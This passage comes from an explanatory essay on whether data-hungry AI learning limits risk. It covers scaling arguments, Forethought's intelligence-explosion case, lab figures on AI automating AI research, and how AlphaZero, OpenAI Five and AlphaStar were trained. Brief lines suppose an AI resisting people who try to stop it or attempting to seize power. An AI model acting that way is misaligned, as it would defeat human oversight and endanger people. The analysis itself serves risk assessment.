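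Patel's figure assumes that the developer split compute optimally between model size and training text. Many developers train smaller models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of text for its size, the same arithmetic gives a saving of about a factor of 29. The formula is also doubtful when extrapolated this far. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to networks of up to 16 billion weights that mostly saw each piece of text once, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that its predictions get worse with further extrapolation in compute.

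Even so, Patel is probably right that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether" and that making today's networks bigger won't move them onto it. But the calculation concerns only how well a model predicts text like its training text.

### Slow learners and narrow learners

Imagine three programs learning to add. The first memorizes thousands of two-digit sums and cannot do 123 + 456. The second also needs thousands of sums, but eventually learns the rule for carrying and can then add numbers of any length. The third is given ten sums, all of which happen to be a number plus 5, and learns to add 5 to everything. The first two are equally inefficient, but only the second generalizes. The third is the most efficient, but the rule it learns is nearly useless.

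So inefficiency can be evidence of poor generalization, though not proof. Memorizing causes both: a learner that stores cases one by one needs many of them and handles the cases in between badly. *LLM catapult*, a speculative proposal for a new way to train language models, builds on this connection by describing a model that would learn from little data, memorize little of it and generalize much more like people do. If developers built such a model and it worked, the deficit view would look much stronger. However, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, written by a sceptic, lists data efficiency and generalization as separate problems.

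In real systems, inefficient training and poor generalization do not always go together. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a language model, after its very slow training, can often pick up a new notation from one example or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the instructions once. The essay also describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a network on about 160 million tokens of computer-generated patterns, in which coloured cells on a grid change according to hidden rules, before training it on ordinary text. The network then learned language up to 1.6 times faster. The patterns helped more than web text did, even when the web text had ten times as many tokens, apparently because the network had practised working out rules. What it learned from the grids carried over to English, although its final predictions improved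 by only about 6% at best.

By contrast, EfficientZero V2, a successor to the Atari program in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, learns very efficiently. It beats the human benchmark on a typical game after about two hours of play, but it has learned only how to play that game. It also does badly at some games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time.

Human efficiency also depends heavily on what people already know. In a 2018 experiment described in the same essay, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or monsters. When the researchers hid the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Chollet's definition puts priors in the denominator, so a comparison that counts a person's hours of practice but ignores everything they learned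 beforehand is unfair by his own measure.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, replied under the essay that the gap remains even in a fair comparison. He says no known general-purpose learning method could produce a competent driver from 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds followed by 30 hours at the wheel. If one existed, he argues, companies would have used it because it would be much easier than their current methods. The essay's author concedes that some ideas are missing but blames part of the problem on the small computers that fit in a car. Byrnes's argument seems stronger, since his test also gives the AI years of experience before it learns to drive.

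### What each side should expect to see

A developer could count the examples and expert hours it takes to teach a model its tenth, hundredth and thousandth skill. The count should fall if learning carries over from one skill to the next, and stay about level if each skill is learned separately. Frank's study did something similar with words, and later words were no easier for the small language models to learn than earlier ones. Companies' total spending on data can't show which view is right, because it would rise in either case as they added skills.

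Small changes to a task can also help test the two views. If the deficit view is right, performance should drop sharply after changes that would hardly trouble a person, and training on one variation should help little with the next. If the cost view is right, these drops should shrink as training gets broader.

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles meant to require only the basic knowledge that people are born with or learn very early. According to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, Chollet doubted that scaled-up language models could solve ARC by themselves, and his colleague Mike Knoop thought that the longer ARC went unsolved, the more likely it was that progress had plateaued. Models have since become much better at it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* interprets the results as a sign that models now need closer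 to a human amount of data to grasp a new pattern.

Chollet's supporters can answer that developers got the improvement by training systems on similar puzzles. They may be right, but if they can always answer this way, no success could count against their view. People who hold the cost view can protect it in the same way, by blaming every failure on a gap in the training data. Both sides would be more convincing if they said in advance how much training a new skill should take.

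### Covering the world in advance

Defenders of the cost view can reply that even if models don't generalize like people, few situations will fall outside the training distribution if developers cover enough of them in training. Patel himself makes a version of this argument about office work. He says most of what an accountant or analyst does is common, so developers can train for it directly and recover the cost over billions of uses.

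A simple model shows when this works. Suppose half the situations in a job are routine and the other half are spread evenly over a million rare types, and the system can handle only types it has met in training. After n random examples, the chance that the next situation is new to it is about

0.5 × e^(−n/2,000,000)

Suppose a system can handle a type of case only after seeing an example of it, and half of all cases are spread evenly over a million rare types. After 1 million examples, the chance that the next case is of a type it hasn't seen is 30%. After 10 million, it is about 0.3%, so practice alone is nearly enough. But if there are a billion rare types, the chance is still almost 50% after 10 million examples. If each example also teaches the system to handle 1,000 similar types, the effect is the same as having only a million types, and the chance falls back to 0.3%. So a system that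 generalizes much worse than a person could still be very capable if it generalizes somewhat and gets a lot of practice.

Practice has to cover the skills a model lacks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes more data from data that cover new skills. More finished financial spreadsheets, for example, won't show a model how an expert builds one. Rogers (2026) raises a harder problem in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, noting that some patterns in the long tail of language are "neither covered nor known". Developers can't invent the facts that go in a summary, even if they can generate more examples of how one should look. Nobody can deliberately collect data on situations they don't know about, though this limits factual knowledge more than skills that a verifier can check.

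How much poor generalization limits a dangerous AI depends on who chooses the situations it faces. A criminal using an AI to break into computers can pick targets that resemble its training data and move on when an attempt fails, so an AI that works only on familiar targets may be good enough. An AI trying to keep control against people who want to stop it can't choose this way, because its opponents will look for situations unlike any in its training.

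## The view that data-hungry AI could build an efficient learner

An AI that needs thousands of examples to learn anything would do badly against opponents who keep surprising it. But it might be good enough at AI research to help build a successor that learns as quickly as people do. The deficit view could then be right about today's systems, and the danger would come from their successors.

The research group Forethought makes the most detailed case for this view in its September 2026 report on data bottlenecks. Forethought expects three phases. First, developers scale up present methods until AI matches human researchers at AI research. Second, AI systems inside a data centre improve AI software faster and faster, in a *software intelligence explosion*. Third, AI learns thousands of specific jobs across the economy. Forethought expects the efficient learner to arrive in the second phase,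 so AI would never have to learn all those jobs with today's methods.

AIs "match" human researchers here if a company would make about as much progress with its AIs and no human researchers as with its human researchers and no AI newer than 2020. Forethought thinks people and AIs together might then achieve ten times what the people could alone, because their strengths differ. The AIs would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable, but the people would still need fewer examples and generalize better.

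### How much AI research AI already does

Forethought is least confident about the first phase, and accepts that a lack of data might delay it significantly. AI can learn from plenty of code, but has far fewer examples of research taste (good judgement about which ideas to try). Skills learned through reinforcement learning also seem to transfer to new tasks only to a limited extent. If that doesn't improve, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most of what AI researchers do.

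Leading AI companies now publish figures on how far this phase has progressed. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

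Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to evaluate Claude, though it plans to give outside evaluators access.

Even an accurate figure of 26% would not mean that research goes much faster. Suppose those tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time, AI now does them instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to 74% of what it was, so research speeds up by a factor of

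1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the real effect could be larger. But the tasks that AI does worst eventually limit the overall pace, as OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* also points out.

By mid-August, according to that report, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output.

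OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which are reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures would overstate the improvement if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understate it if they are assigning more ambitious tasks.

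Outsiders have found this hard to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Later in November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

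Estimates also differ on how much faster staff must work before AI progress doubles. Redwood Research guesses about five times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and thinks another group's forecasting model implies about eight. Anthropic's estimate was much higher, roughly ten times the boost it was then seeing.

AI does a large and growing share of the work of carrying out research but plays very little part in choosing what to research. The headline numbers therefore support Forethought's view less strongly than they appear to, because finding a new way to learn may depend more on choosing the right idea than on running more experiments.

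### Whether an inefficient researcher could find an efficient method

Patel doubts that data-hungry AI could build an efficient learner. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that companies pay for training tasks that teach AI to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training would soon be pointless if a human-like learner were close, because the learner would pick up such skills on the job. He also argues that AGI isn't close if such a learner isn't.

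Patel has heard the reply that the drilling is only a step towards an automated researcher, and that millions of copies of it would then work out how to learn efficiently. He finds this "super implausible", because people have worked on the problem for most of a century and the automated researcher would lack a child's basic ability to learn. It also wouldn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so he takes the companies' spending on drilling such skills as a sign that they expect poor generalization to continue.

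The spending is weak evidence, since models that can use office software earn money now. A company that thought an efficient learner might be two years away or ten would sensibly pay both to drill models on such software and to research more efficient learning. Patel accepts that teaching a common tool once can be cheaper than having every copy learn it, but he argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. A developer could train a model to do this, but it would not be profitable to repeat the training for each laboratory's way of preparing slides and then for every other small task there.

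His comparison with children doesn't settle the question either. Natural selection can't learn as a child does, yet it produced human learning, though it needed an enormous search. Inefficient learning would matter most for an AI doing research if it had to keep learning from its own discoveries.

Forethought calls this problem the *paradigm tax*. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI invented something equally important, no such material would exist. It could write up the discovery, but a model that needs huge amounts of data wouldn't learn much from a few papers. AI might therefore match people at today's methods, speed up research for a while, and then fall behind again as its own inventions replaced the methods it had trained on.

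Developers could respond by having AI generate a lot of varied material about each new technique. That takes work and compute, and models often learn less from machine-written text than from human text. Developers could also improve how models learn within a conversation or from few examples. Forethought expects some mixture of these approaches to work, but with slower progress.

Another difficulty is what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Until now, developers have improved their data largely by filtering out bad material and paying experts to demonstrate what they know. Once AI is better than the experts, it can't improve by copying them and has to produce better examples than any it has seen. It can still do this by thinking for longer, or by practising on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

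Why wouldn't these costs stop the explosion? Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, giving 12, 6 and 3 months. If poor data makes every step 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress starts later but still accelerates. More generally, let each step take q times as long as the last without any data problem, and let the delay from poor data grow by a factor g at each step. Each step then takes

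q × g

times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if this is below 1. Forethought assumes that the handicap stays about the same, so g is 1. But if q is one half and the handicap doubles at every step, acceleration disappears.

The handicap could grow if each invention takes AI further from anything people have written about. It could also shrink, because a system that gets better at learning from few examples needs less material about the next technique. Forethought's argument depends on the second effect being at least as strong as the first. Forethought thinks data problems are unlikely to make the explosion take more than twice as long.

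Past progress gives the forecast weaker support. The forecast extrapolates a trend of getting the same ability from less compute and data, but Forethought says that much of the measured gain may come from better data, and that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient training has become. Forethought also concedes that some new methods help only in larger training runs. If compute stayed fixed, software might improve half as fast, which "could very plausibly block" the explosion. Forethought calls this a compute bottleneck, but it would also keep AI inefficient.

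### Whether a new way of learning would carry over

If AI researchers do find a method that learns efficiently on tasks inside a data centre, people who hold the deficit view might expect it to fail elsewhere.

Forethought replies that a learning algorithm is different from a network trained with it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it later worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to learn string theory. Developers also have an advantage over evolution because they can test directly whether a learning method works in new areas. They could develop a method on mathematics and coding, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an awkward government computer system.

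The distinction is sound, and it answers much of the deficit view. But the argument depends on a method staying *efficient* in a new field, and two of the examples show only that a method can still work in one. AlphaZero needs a great many games to learn either chess or Go, and Transformers need a lot of data for both text and images. EfficientZero is a better example because the same method learns many Atari games from little play, though it struggles where rewards are rare. The best evidence is human learning, which has stayed efficient in fields that didn't exist when it evolved.

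Even a very efficient learner would need data on each job. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in an occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would give AI more than 300 years of experience. Employers might refuse to share what makes them competitive, but AI developers could pay them well or train a separate model for each employer's exclusive use. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion.

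But those 300 years would consist of four-month stretches, so none would show both a decision and results that arrive two years later. More cameras would not help, although existing records of old decisions might.

### Work that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed makes a more general objection in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that AI may automate AI research, but doubts that broad superintelligence would quickly follow. He argues that the data AI would need for most tasks don't exist at all, so even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency wouldn't help.

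The internet contains a great deal of writing about tasks but few records of people doing them. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself. He asks how well AI would code if the internet had never existed, and guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data. He thinks most other work lacks this kind of data now.

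Reed questions whether AI researchers could simulate the missing practice. He argues that they would have no way to tell whether a higher score on a simulated task meant more skill at the real one. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A finding from Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is consistent with this concern. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models on its own real work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of benchmark results.

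Reed's other reason draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information comes into existence only when people act. Nobody can look up what customers will pay for a new kind of product, because many of them don't know until someone offers it. Reed expects an AI that has just left the data centre to run into the same problem he has when he plays Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and within about five minutes the game looks nothing like the plan.

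Forethought can answer that a person starting a new job also has no record of doing it. Reed's figure of zero covers only the data that exists before the learner starts, and an efficient learner would create its own by trying things and watching what happens. Reed anticipates this reply and argues that nobody could develop such a learner without a diverse set of real problems to test it on.

Here Forethought has the stronger argument. Developers need unfamiliar tasks to test whether a method learns new things quickly, and computers can supply a great variety of them. Reed has the stronger argument on speed. Customers, voters and rivals take time to react however fast the AI learns, and some of them will change their behaviour in response to it. The two disagree less about where the data must come from than about how long it would take to collect, and neither has much evidence on the timing.

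Reed's objection is also weakest when applied to AI research itself. He notes that AI companies are their own customers for coding tools, and researchers can get real results from machine learning experiments without waiting for a market. So he gives little reason to expect the second phase to stall. He does doubt that a newly built system could succeed at tasks outside AI research, such as managing a large company or curing Alzheimer's disease. Those doubts matter for whether the system would be dangerous across many domains, but much less for the harm it could do through computers alone.

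### If people find the better method first

Byrnes thinks an efficient learner is coming whether or not today's AI can build it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will probably find a different method in the next 5 to 25 years. He expects that method to resemble the brain. He believes intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found yet, because the instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome and one brain design has been enough for farming, science and rockets. Language models might help researchers look for it, much as programming tools do.

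Byrnes guesses that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario allows millions of person-years for the same stage. Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating people, which takes them quickly to the edge of human knowledge but leaves them with few ways to go further. A brain-like learner would have to work everything out for itself, so it would take longer to become useful, but the same learning process that got it to human level should take it further, as happened with AlphaZero.

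He also expects training to be very cheap, at less than a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 operations a second, would need

2 × 10^22 / (10 × 10^15) = 2,000,000 seconds

or 23 days at full speed. That is close to his estimate of a couple of weeks. Byrnes doesn't defend the compute figure in the essay, and it rests on his opinions about what the brain computes.

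Byrnes argues that an efficient learning method could exist even though nobody has found it, because good ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He adds that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. But he concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a great deal of money.

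In a reply to the essay, a commenter argues that the transition would be slower. Early versions of the new method would be inefficient, and developers would combine them with language models and run them on huge clusters. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The commenter also sees AlphaZero's progress as less abrupt than Byrnes suggests, estimating that it takes 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best player. A method with a simple core can also take years to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet researchers needed many years to develop them.

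These are good reasons to expect some warning, but not to expect AI to stay inefficient. Byrnes, however, expects little warning. He thinks the new method could look like an obscure research project until two years or less before superintelligence, so people could infer almost nothing about how close it was from how poorly today's models learn. He also thinks the most dangerous AI research is the search for something better than language models, which is the kind of work LeCun's company does.

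## Superhuman play from millions of games

AlphaZero, Byrnes's example of a learner that keeps improving past human level, also needed far more practice than any person gets. It taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing tens of millions of games of each, and beat the strongest programs at all three. OpenAI and DeepMind then trained systems for two video games that are a little closer to real life, because players see only part of the map and must act quickly.

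In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that specialists had thought grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away. AlphaGo started by imitating human games, whereas AlphaZero used none.

### How AlphaZero trains

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network and a search procedure that improve each other. For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible move (together called p) and an estimate of the final result (v), which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights are random at first, so both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats these steps:

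1. The network looks at the current position and produces p and v.
2. The program explores 800 possible continuations. It favours moves that the network thinks likely, moves that lead to positions the network rates highly, and moves it has not tried much yet. The share of attempts that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
3. The program picks a move at random according to π. The other side, which uses the same network, does likewise until the game ends.
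4. The rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The new network plays the next games.

Search looks ahead, so π is better than p on average. Search helps even an untrained network, because some continuations near the end of a game reach checkmate, which the rules score correctly. Once the network can evaluate positions just before checkmate, search can use those evaluations to assess slightly earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening.

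The quantity that training tries to make small is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. Suppose there are three legal moves, to which the network gives 50%, 30% and 20%, while search gives 10%, 70% and 20%. The term is then

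−(0.1 × ln 0.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 1.23

It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the network gave the same percentages as the search.

In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and c is a small constant. The term penalizes large weights to discourage overfitting, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments with limited text.

The estimate v is a value function of the kind Sutskever described. AlphaZero has to learn it from the results of games, and each game produces only one. That result is a poor guide to any single position in the game, since a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders later. Averaging over many games removes most of this noise, which is one reason the method needs so many.

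### The bill for chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the practice games and another 64 to train the networks. AlphaZero then played matches against the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo, and AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught Go program.

A year later, *Science* published the final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Go training now took 13 days instead of 34 hours. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the number of Go games had also risen more than sixfold and asked whether the new number was a typo. The figures for chess and shogi stayed the same.

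| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice games (2017) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (2017) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Result of 100 games (2017) | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| Practice games (2018) | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |
| Training time (2018) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Match result (2018) | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 91.2% won | 61% won |

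The 2018 matches also addressed some complaints about the earlier ones. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* reports that critics had objected to the fixed minute per move and to hardware that was hard to compare with Stockfish's. In the new matches, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero still won clearly, although most of the chess games were draws.

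AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, or about 1,360 games a second. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, which AlphaZero played in a little over two minutes. Its full training took about 240 times as many games as that person would play. It first outplayed Stockfish after four hours, or roughly 19 million games, which is still more than 100 times the person's total. Training took only nine hours because AlphaZero used 5,000 chips. One chip would have needed about five years to play the same games.

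The network's heavy use of data was partly DeepMind's choice. DeepMind trained it on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions. If a chess game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, the practice games contained about 3.5 billion. So the network trained on each position less than once on average, whereas a person who lost an interesting game would go back over it. DeepMind had little reason to use fewer games when new ones were so easy to generate, so the network may have needed far fewer than the 44 million it played.

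A Go position means the same thing if someone rotates or reflects the board, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training positions out of every one. DeepMind dropped this technique from AlphaZero because it doesn't work for chess or shogi, so AlphaZero had to learn the symmetry from games, though any person sees it at once.

But AlphaZero can't have succeeded by memorizing positions. With about 35 legal moves a turn, there are nearly 3 × 10^15 possible sequences of ten moves, and AlphaZero trained on only a few billion positions. Nearly every serious game soon reaches a position the network has never seen, and it plays those positions very well. An inefficient learner can therefore generalize very well within a game, which counts against a simple version of the deficit view.

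But skill at one game did not carry over to another, as Forethought pointed out about chess and Go. DeepMind reused the learning method and nearly all its settings but trained a separate network for each game. In their 2018 summary, *AlphaZero*, Silver and colleagues call flexibility a major challenge and admit that highly skilled AI systems often fail at slightly modified tasks.

### OpenAI Five and 45,000 years of Dota

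In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's bases. Each player controls a "hero" with unusual powers. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and most of the map is hidden. Berner, Brockman and colleagues estimate in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that their system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with 80 moves in chess.

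A win after 20,000 decisions gives little information about which ones were good. The team therefore added smaller rewards for things like collecting resources and staying alive, which it says were important for success. OpenAI Five played 80% of its practice games against its current version and the rest against older ones.

Training ran for 180 days over a ten-month period and used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the system practiced for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. A person who played eight hours a day for 15 years would accumulate five years of play.

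On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. The system had lost its live matches against professionals the previous summer, and OpenAI credits the improvement mainly to eight times as much training compute. OpenAI had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms and was surprised that it mainly needed scale. This result is strong, direct support for the cost view.

OpenAI Five played a cut-down version of the game, though, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few of the items. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy, and the system received data directly from the game instead of looking around a screen. OpenAI spent several weeks training it with up to 25 heroes. It reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones, but it was not learning fast enough to reach professional level before the match, and nobody had worked out why. It may only have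 needed more time, but adding a hero is a small change compared with the variety of the real world.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. Berner and colleagues held the event because machine learning systems often do badly in unexpected situations. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.0% if the 3,140 games that people abandoned are left out. Within those four days, 29 teams found a way to beat it, winning 42 games between them.

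However, OpenAI Five could play alongside people, even though it had trained only with copies of itself as teammates. OpenAI had assumed that playing with people would take dedicated training and was very surprised that it didn't.

After the match, the researchers trained a new version from scratch, using the final code and game rules. It used about 20% of the original compute and won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Most of the original compute had apparently gone into working out how to train the system while the game and the software kept changing.

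### AlphaStar's league

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build economies and armies and fight each other in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step and had to take thousands of actions before it learned who had won. According to the paper *AlphaStar* (2019), a system with no prior knowledge would have had almost no chance of finding good strategies.

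In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Later training also penalized it for straying too far from human play. In a simplified test, the full method reached a skill rating of 1,540, while a version that used no human data reached 149, on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0.

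Plain self-play has another problem in a game like this, where strategy A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls such games non-transitive. A program that learns only to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies and forget how to beat earlier versions.

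DeepMind's answer was a league of 12 programs in training, along with saved copies of their earlier selves, which grew to almost 900 players. Three were the main programs, one for each of the game's "races", and the other nine specialised in finding weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole. For many of its games, a main program met past opponents with a frequency proportional to

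(1 − x)^k

where x is its chance of beating that opponent and k is a positive number that the designers choose. With k = 2, it would meet an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. It would never meet an opponent it always beats. Practice therefore went where the program was weakest.

Each program trained for 44 days on 32 chips. In an earlier version, each program had trained for 14 days and played the equivalent of up to 200 years, according to a DeepMind statement quoted by bit-tech. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said that was about 10 million games. The final version probably played much more, since DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at once for each program. If the matches ran at normal speed, each program would have played about 1,900 years in 44 days.

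AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's official European server, with limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could view at once. It reached the top league with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of ranked players. Scientific American placed it in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players, which leaves about 135 people above it, so it was not superhuman. Its opponents also had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues say the test did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit its weaknesses by playing it repeatedly, and the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some weaknesses.

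### What made the practice cheap

All three systems had an accurate simulator, because the game itself was the simulator. AlphaZero needed one even to choose a move, since its search uses the rules to work out where each continuation would lead. The score was clear, and a new game could start at any time. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, using only electricity and chip time. Self-play also supplied an opponent of about the right strength at every stage.

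Berner and colleagues suspect that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that developers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it in parallel. Their own training depended on running many games in parallel. OpenAI ran the practice games at about half normal speed because that let it run slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, getting 250 years of play a day takes about 180,000 simultaneous games.

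Very few important activities exist in 180,000 identical copies. If each attempt at a real task takes a day and a developer can run 1,000 at once, 44 million attempts would take 120 years. A developer might be able to make 1,000 customer phone calls at once, but no one can hold 1,000 practice versions of the same election.

Real tasks often lack a clear score, too. People can disagree for decades about whether a policy succeeded, whereas the rules of chess determine who won. Real tasks are also hard to reset when mistakes do lasting damage. For example, a failed attempt to seize power would probably put people on their guard, so the next attempt would not start from the same position.

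A changing environment is a subtler difficulty. The makers of Dota 2 kept revising the game, and OpenAI moved its system to a new version eight days before the match with OG. It could do this because it had methods for carrying over most of what the network had already learned. But the game's makers had also, in effect, given OpenAI an exact simulator of the new rules, which nobody provides when a real market or a real enemy changes.

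These gaps matter less as systems learn from less practice, which EfficientZero did with Atari games. A later open-source Go program could go from random moves to strong amateur play in a few days on three or four graphics cards. Such improvements don't help much where even a few hundred attempts are too many.

A simulator doesn't always have to be perfect, either. OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a block using only simulated practice, and the skill then worked on a physical hand. But the physics of a hand and a block is well understood, unlike the behavior of the customers in Reed's objection.

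## Problems and checks made by machines

A mathematical proof or a computer program needs no simulated customers, because a computer can check either one directly. Developers have used this to produce practice in bulk outside games. The usual loop resembles AlphaZero's, with a verifier in place of the rules of chess:

1. A program or a language model generates a problem.
2. The model in training attempts it many times.
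3. A verifier checks each attempt.
4. The training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely, and the loop starts again with a new problem.

The loop can improve a model beyond its own typical answers because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may have to rule out 22 primes before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

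Finding a proof can take years, whereas checking it means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Its *kernel*, a small program, tests every step. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that a new checker checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

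### Problems at the right difficulty

In a common method called GRPO, the training procedure scores a group of attempts at the same problem and subtracts the group's average from each score. Attempts with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result become less likely. With eight attempts, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, it works out like this:

| Attempts that pass | Average score | Result for each pass | Result for each failure |
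|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none failed |

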